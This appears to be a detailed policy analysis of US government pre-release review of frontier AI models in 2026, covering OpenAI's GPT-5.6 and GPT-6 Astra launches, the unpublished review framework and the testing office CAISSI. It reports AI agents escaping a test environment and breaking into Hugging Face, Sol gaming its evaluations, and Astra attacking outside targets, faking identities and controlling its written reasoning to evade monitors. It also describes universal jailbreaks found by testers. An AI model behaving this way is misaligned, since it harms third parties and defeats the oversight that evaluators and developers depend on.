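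Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to begin the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. This is the strongest evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general, but it isn't conclusive, because the request came after members of Congress had asked whether Commerce was treating all developers alike. The government also treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch. This may be partly because OpenAI agreed to the request, while Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

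Personal relations also affected the settlement. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei mostly stayed out of the negotiations, which reduced friction. His co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead, and Lutnick addressed the June letters easing the controls to Brown. In September, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted the commerce secretary as saying he now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

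The evidence is consistent with officials having a real security concern and pursuing it more aggressively because they distrusted Anthropic. It does not show that they invented the concern to punish the company. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how the administration would have treated a company it was on better terms with over the same jailbreak.

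## June and July 2026: the limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies on 26 June, the same day Lutnick let a listed set of organisations use Mythos 5 again. The White House had asked OpenAI to start with a small group. The public got GPT-5.6 13 days later, on 9 July.

### The request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs half as much, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. This cooperation began before Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5, so the order to Anthropic did not cause it.

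The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman told his staff about it on 24 June. The next day, The Information broke the story, and Altman sent staff a memo saying he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick also discussed the model with Altman that Wednesday. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the call as a warning not to release it publicly without the agencies' approval. Neither account mentions a letter or a legal power. But Lutnick had signed the order to Anthropic only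 12 days earlier, and Altman would have known what refusing might lead to.

The administration was worried about hacking. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The preview restricted all three GPT-5.6 models, but this concern explains the limits on Sol better than the limits on the other two. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Luna scored lower on OpenAI's own hacking challenges than GPT-5.5, which customers had been using since April.

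### Who approved the partners

OpenAI and the White House have described the government's part in choosing the first customers in several ways. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had told officials who the partners were. Altman's memo went much further. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said at a briefing on 26 June that the company had sent the government a list and received feedback on it, but that they could not share how the White House was approving customers. In July a White House official told Axios that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

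| Account | The government's part | Level on the scale, if accurate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 26 June | Partners' participation was "shared with the government" | Notice, as far as the list is concerned |
| Altman's memo, 25 June | Officials were "approving access customer by customer" | Say over recipients |
| OpenAI executives, 26 June | Officials gave feedback on a list of names | Say over recipients, if OpenAI had to follow the feedback |
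| White House official, July | "No such permission is required or granted" | Request at most |

The evidence favours Altman's version, though he may have wanted his staff to blame officials for the delay. OpenAI gave reporters much the same account. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, according to OpenAI, the government had to clear customers first. Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve customers individually or limit them to about 20.

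The White House official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to ask. But a company can choose to wait for officials' answer even when it is legally free to ignore them. The launch therefore reached the fifth of the six levels, at which officials have a say over who receives the model. Even so, no report identifies a recipient that officials added or removed, and OpenAI's announcement does not list the partners. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that some access would run through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models.

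OpenAI planned to add more companies the following week, including some outside the United States. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that by 8 July early reviewers were praising the model's speed and mathematical skill. It is unclear whether officials had also cleared each of these reviewers.

The launch roughly followed the sequence in Trump's executive order of 2 June, but the agencies had not yet finished the framework the order called for. In late June, OpenAI and the officials were working without written rules on how long a review could last or what a partner had to prove.

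### How good GPT-5.6 was at hacking

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is "Critical" if it can write working zero-day exploits for many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High and none Critical.

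The main evidence against a Critical rating came from a test in which Sol searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. It worked for days at a time, found plausible memory errors, and turned some into building blocks for an exploit, but it never assembled a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model could search widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort.

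Outside testers compared Sol with GPT-5.5. UK AISI ran its usual hacking challenges and simulated attacks. Irregular, a security company, asked the models to find and exploit unknown flaws in current commercial software and devices.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges (UK AISI) | 85% | 95% |
| "The Last Ones", 32 steps, completed (UK AISI) | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
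| "Doing Life", reached step 21 of 23 (UK AISI) | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Unknown flaws in current products (Irregular) | 11 of 205 challenges | 19 of 197 challenges |

The margins of error on the expert-level scores, about 10 points either way, are as large as the difference between the models. Officials still had good grounds for calling Sol "Mythos-like". The result on "The Last Ones" is more informative. UK AISI had earlier recorded six completions in ten for the newer version of Mythos Preview, so on this test Sol was at least as good as the model Anthropic had kept from the public. OpenAI also described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, while producing about a third as much output.

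UK AISI cautiously concluded, as it had for Mythos Preview, that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Irregular was less impressed and rated Sol's offensive skills as equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's.

### The tests during the preview

According to Axios, CAISI did the government's additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. No CAISI report on GPT-5.6 is public. The biology and cybersecurity chapters of the GPT-5.6 system card include results from UK AISI and private testers but none from CAISI. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 system card has a CAISI section in both chapters, which suggests that CAISI tested that model too.

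CAISI was still publishing some of its work. The day before GPT-5.6 went on general release, it put out *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model that the US government could not hold back. But it had not made public its view of GPT-5.6, which it had just helped to delay.

More is known about the British tests. Over several rounds, UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The testers could see OpenAI's exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live labels from the classifiers, none of which a real attacker would see. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before the public launch, but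 UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Four private security firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, into the preview. OpenAI reported dealing with everything they found before launch. It did not date the British rounds, but they appear in the July system card and not in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June.

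METR (2026), a research organisation, published an outside evaluation on the first day of the preview. It tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete on its own. The model cheated on the tests so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, that METR did not consider the result reliable. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

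### What changed before 9 July

Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release that Thursday. In an interview on launch day (CNBC, 2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the process. He said government testers would find something, and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Cairncross as the officials he had worked with. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) noted that he gave no details of the changes.

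In the July system card, OpenAI added to its list of the most important things to know that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. Because this would also stop some harmless work, OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, an option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. The June card mentions neither the increased blocking nor the retry option. However, OpenAI compared Sol with older models, not with the preview version, so some of the stricter blocking may have been in place from the start.

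This and the fixes for reported jailbreaks are good evidence that the safeguards changed. There is no sign that OpenAI retrained the model. For example, the scores in the two cards for refusing dangerous biology requests are identical to three decimal places, although OpenAI may have reprinted the June results.

It is harder to tell how much safer the product became. On OpenAI's test set, the monitoring system caught 81.6 percent of dangerous hacking cases in June and 80.6 percent in July, but that test might not show the benefit of closing a specific jailbreak. Outsiders also cannot tell which changes came from CAISI and which from UK AISI or the private firms, because all of them were reporting problems at around the same time.

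### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI agreed to the request but criticised it in the same announcement, writing that such reviews should not become "the long-term default", because they kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed because it thought a short preview was the surest way to a general release within weeks. In the meantime, it said it would help the administration develop the framework under the executive order and a repeatable process for later models.

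The strongest part of the objection is that a delay could hurt defenders more than attackers, because OpenAI's tests indicated that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. But this argument depends on the safeguards working, and UK AISI broke them in every round of testing. If some of those rounds took place during the preview, the delay gave OpenAI time to fix weaknesses that would have remained in a public launch on 26 June.

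Altman was more positive about the review by launch day. He told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair, quick", and that he expected the next review to go more smoothly. He also praised the officials' technical ability. He had reason to be polite, since the same officials would review his next model, but he had also released this one roughly when he had hoped to.

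Whether or not it needed government approval, OpenAI gave up some control over that release date by waiting for the testers to finish. When the preview began, OpenAI said the government supported a broad launch if the extra testing raised no concerns, Axios reported. Before the launch, the company said it had received a green light from US government leadership, according to Smillie. The White House official rejected that description and called all the tests and meetings voluntary.

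### How the request differed from the order to Anthropic

According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5 while they waited for GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using.

The legal difference was just as large. Anthropic would have broken the law by serving foreign users, whereas OpenAI received a request, described its cooperation as voluntary, and could plan to include foreign partners within a week. WIRED doubted that cooperation was really voluntary so soon after the Anthropic order, and others went further, accusing the government of running an informal licensing system.

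OpenAI's willingness to wait while it made repairs is a likelier explanation for its gentler treatment than the results of the safeguard tests. The government had acted against Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. UK AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and expected more, yet the model went on general release. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI gave the testers unusually detailed information about its defences and no published test has tried the same attacks on both models.

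## August to November 2026: the unpublished framework and the office that tests models

About three weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general release, officials finished the framework that Trump's June order had called for, meeting the 1 August deadline. The White House has not published the framework, and most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended briefings and from a lawsuit.

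### The briefing on 4 August

On Tuesday 4 August, White House officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that various smaller companies also attended. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, because officials held more than one meeting that day.

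Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported just before the meeting that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details, presumably those of the final version.

### What people who saw it described

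Most of the known contents come from sources who spoke to Axios and Nolan that week.

| Subject | What sources described | What remains secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk |
| Test of hacking ability | The June order makes the test and its threshold classified | The tasks and the passing score |
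| Timing | Government access for up to 30 days before release, to a model as close to launch as possible | When companies began using the framework |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Reviewers | Officials from various parts of the administration | Which officials, and who decides if they disagree |
| Trusted partners | Nothing specific | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |
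| Open-weight models | Excluded | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |

The definition of a covered model, as described, may be broader than the order's, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons as well as hacking. But the phrase could equally be a loose summary of the order's cyber threshold.

Asking for nearly finished models lets testers examine roughly what customers will get, but it also means a company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks before any official sees it. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased model was involved. A review just before launch would do little to prevent an incident like that.

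Nolan took the limits on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. If so, a 30-day review would limit the company's internal use of its best model as well as delay the launch. The limits might instead apply to government employees, since the order called for protection against misuse by insiders.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The framework provides for no review of open-weight models before release, which is the only time a government can affect who gets them.

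One reason for the exemption is that open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones. Another, in AFP's view, is that the administration wanted to help the United States compete with China. A voluntary American review was also unlikely to attract DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, the Chinese developers whose open models worry Washington most, so in practice the exemption matters more for American developers of open models, such as Meta and Nvidia.

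Those developers may not benefit from it. They avoid a review that could delay them, but some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company building a closed model must instead decide whether to volunteer for a process whose rules its largest competitors have seen but it has not.

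### The argument over secrecy

The administration has only briefly explained why it is keeping the framework private. A White House official told Axios that officials would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has also argued that national security tests could contain classified information and that parts of the process need to stay secret.

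The government has good reason to hide the test itself, because attackers could learn from the tasks which weaknesses it worries about, and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But publishing the definition of a covered model, the stages of the review or the list of agencies involved would reveal neither the tasks nor the threshold. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly accepted secrecy for details that would help an attacker but argued for publishing the definitions and evaluation criteria. It also argued that an outside evaluation is meant to give the public a reason to trust a company's safety claims, and that a hidden one cannot do this.

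Both supporters and opponents of stronger AI regulation have criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public and had co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to bring that about. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

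The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Officials could review one company's model in a week and take the full month over another's, and outsiders would be unable to compare the two. No evidence has emerged that they have, but the order against Anthropic in June makes the suspicion understandable.

### What the lawsuit has revealed

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four agencies in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). It asked for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the reviews.

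On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply. The index includes a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the signing.

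The government withheld the framework under three exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged internal communications, such as advice and drafts. Exemption 1 is surprising because the framework was unclassified in August, when the White House official defended withholding it. Officials may have classified it since, or only part of it may be classified. Exemption 5 also seems ill-suited to a finished document that officials had already discussed with outside companies. The index does not settle either point.

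### Which office does what

Several offices share the work, and the one that tests models has little say over what happens afterwards.

| Body | Its part |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Its director determines which models the order covers. |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross's office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios's office joined in the request to OpenAI. |
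| Commerce Department | It houses the testing office and can impose export controls, as it did on Anthropic. |
| CAISSI | It tests models and is the companies' main contact in the government for testing. |
| Super Intelligence Force | Since October it has coordinated AI policy across the government. |

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was formerly called CAISI. The new name matches a 29 September order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications.

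A separate programme, Gold Eagle, may also affect who gets early access. The government set it up in July as a clearinghouse where industry partners report software vulnerabilities, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The government has not disclosed the partners or their terms. Assodigitale's *Sicurezza dell’AI, causa contro quattro agenzie Usa per svelare i criteri segreti* (2026) reports that the White House confirmed using Gold Eagle in its model reviews but did not explain how. Companies that find and fix flaws for the clearinghouse would be natural candidates for early access to a powerful hacking model, but no public document links Gold Eagle's partners to the companies given early access.

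Protect Democracy says in its lawsuit that the Gold Eagle programme relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress was due to decide by 11 December whether to renew those protections, and the group complained that legislators would vote without knowing how the programme worked.

### CAISSI's money, leaders and reports

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. The free usage that Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's participants in April was worth up to ten times CAISSI's annual budget.

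The office has also lacked steady leadership. One director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while still running NIST, CAISSI's parent agency. The office still had no permanent director in November.

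CAISI has stopped publishing its research too. It was still releasing reports in early July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. It may still be testing American models thoroughly in private, but without reports, other researchers cannot check its methods and customers cannot learn whether it found a problem in a model already on sale.

More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave. Older methods check only the result, so an agent that booked the right flight would pass even if it made a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, a tester has to examine every step, which takes far more effort than marking a list of answers when the agent works for hours.

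### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story that cites The Information. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

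Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. A finding could also be used against a company the president dislikes, which is hard to dismiss given Anthropic's history with the administration. Nobody has produced an example of either, but CAISSI no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would probably not notice one.

Others think the move could help. Testers who work near the president may get more attention and perhaps more money, and CAISSI needs both. The GPT-5.6 review partly supports this view, because CAISI did the testing while White House offices and Lutnick dealt with OpenAI over the release. Direct communication between them might have saved time. The argument about money is more speculative because the president can propose a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it.

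A testing office can be independent while being part of government. UK AISI sits within a government ministry and, like CAISSI, keeps some results private. But it regularly publishes others, including its tests of Mythos Preview, so readers can compare its findings with a company's claims. CAISSI could address much of the worry about it by resuming publication, whoever its staff report to.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

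On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, by then called SpaceXAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISSI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

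The accord calls for four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

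None of the layers gives officials a role in a launch. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still have a launch that the six-level scale rates as having no government involvement.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. By November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they can already limit what outside evaluators see and stop using an evaluator they dislike.

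The promises may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company that breaks them could face a case for unfair or deceptive practices. A publicly traded company could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors. Customers might write the four layers into contracts, and courts might treat them as part of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. These effects would generally follow a failure, when the model might already be in use.

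Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. In May, Cairncross had proposed a testing centre under the director's office. The force's members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members.

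Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's membership partly answers this criticism, because his agency enforces consumer law. The Force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

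Trump gave the Force the job of coordinating federal policy, and there is no report that it has the power to review or delay a model. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. It will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents involving AI. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the recommendations are due on 1 February 2027.

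## September to December 2026: launches after the framework

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September, is the best documented since officials finished the framework in early August. The Trump administration reviewed the model before its release. OpenAI had also delayed the release, for reasons that began in July, when the company lost control of some AI agents it was testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

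OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, a model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack that retrieves a hidden flag. Even Astra later solved only 1.3 percent of the hardest tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

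The attack involved two models that OpenAI was testing, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, but Astra was not one of them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit responded to the attack and gave the state no part in any launch.

After the break-in, OpenAI had to secure its tests as well as its releases. The models had attacked another company from inside a test, before any customer could use them, so withholding a dangerous hosted model from release was not enough to protect the public.

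### The delays OpenAI imposed on itself

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Each project could resume only after OpenAI had checked it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

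On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

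| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Effect on Astra's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks after the break-in | Probably some delay, because part of the paused training was for Astra |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August, until each project met them | Delay to development and release |
| A large training run for later versions of Astra | Until 28 August | None |

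OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days Astra was delayed. Under the new rules, automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used software tools. If they detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, they paged staff, who were expected to stop the work unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself.

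The evidence suggests that OpenAI, not the government, caused these delays. OpenAI consistently attributed them to the break-in and to its own framework. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). That counts as notice on the six-level scale. Both OpenAI and the government had reason to call the delay voluntary, but OpenAI also described specific repairs it needed time to make.

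### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The most important evidence came from attacks on well-protected software, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to complete.

This time, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and a goal. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain malicious web pages, and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to get from an ordinary account to full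 control.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares the two models on several other tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 |
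| Working out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the test built from known browser flaws, but part of that score may come from memorisation. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time on this version. The two tests count success differently, so the gap between the scores does not measure how much Astra had memorised. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

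The outside evidence for the Critical rating is weaker than OpenAI's own. Irregular saw Astra break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not into a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but its published expert tests describe two. OpenAI therefore rated Astra cautiously, and the Critical rating obliged it to apply stronger safeguards than a High rating would have.

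### Whether the safeguards were ready

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking requests disguised as harmless or otherwise designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private security firms tried to jailbreak the whole system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, but the system card reports no similar British attempt on Astra's, so the two launches are hard to compare on this point.

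OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July break-in. For the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the company planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the second flag in more than half of its attempts, and Astra never did.

UK AISI's results were less reassuring. It put Astra in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much that affected the model's behaviour.

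Astra was also harder to supervise than its predecessor. Companies look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote there. It could also do more without written reasoning. UK AISI estimated that it could solve mathematics problems this way that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the trend serious but released Astra because it broke rules less often in other tests.

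Some outside testers had little time despite the weeks of delay. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days. It warned that the low rates of bad behaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. UK AISI also cited limited time and could not finish its tests of how easily Astra can be monitored when working as an agent.

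### The government's review

The day before the launch, Commerce Secretary Lutnick interviewed Altman on stage at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

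Little else about the review is public. OpenAI's system card lists UK AISI, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and other outside testers, but no US government office. Altman did not tell Axios what the officials had found or whether OpenAI had changed anything in response. After the GPT-5.6 review, by contrast, he had mentioned "many changes".

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and it released the model 27 days later. If officials first got access on or after 7 August, their review took at most 27 days, less than the 30 that the framework allows. But they may have had the model earlier, as they did with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI began showing them about a month before its preview.

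There is no report that officials asked OpenAI to postpone the launch or change the list of first users, so on the public evidence Astra ranks at the testing level, two below GPT-5.6. The government may have had less reason to intervene this time because OpenAI had already slowed down and planned a limited launch on its own.

### Who got Astra first

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, the newer name for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company promised that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and developers would get the model within days. Gulf News reported that people on the free and cheapest paid plans would not get it.

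Notebookcheck describes the wider release as a gradual rollout in which access could differ between OpenAI's products. Plus subscribers got limited use of Astra in the company's work and coding tools. Using it in the ordinary chat window required a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month and allowed 50 messages a week at that price.

Most of these customers did not get Astra's full hacking capabilities. For advanced security work, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to add verified defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a program demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI separated these levels of access through settings, whereas Anthropic had done so in June through two product names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

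9to5Mac likened the release to that of GPT-5.6, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The releases were similar for customers, but the White House had asked for the short list in June, whereas OpenAI appears to have chosen to use one itself in September.

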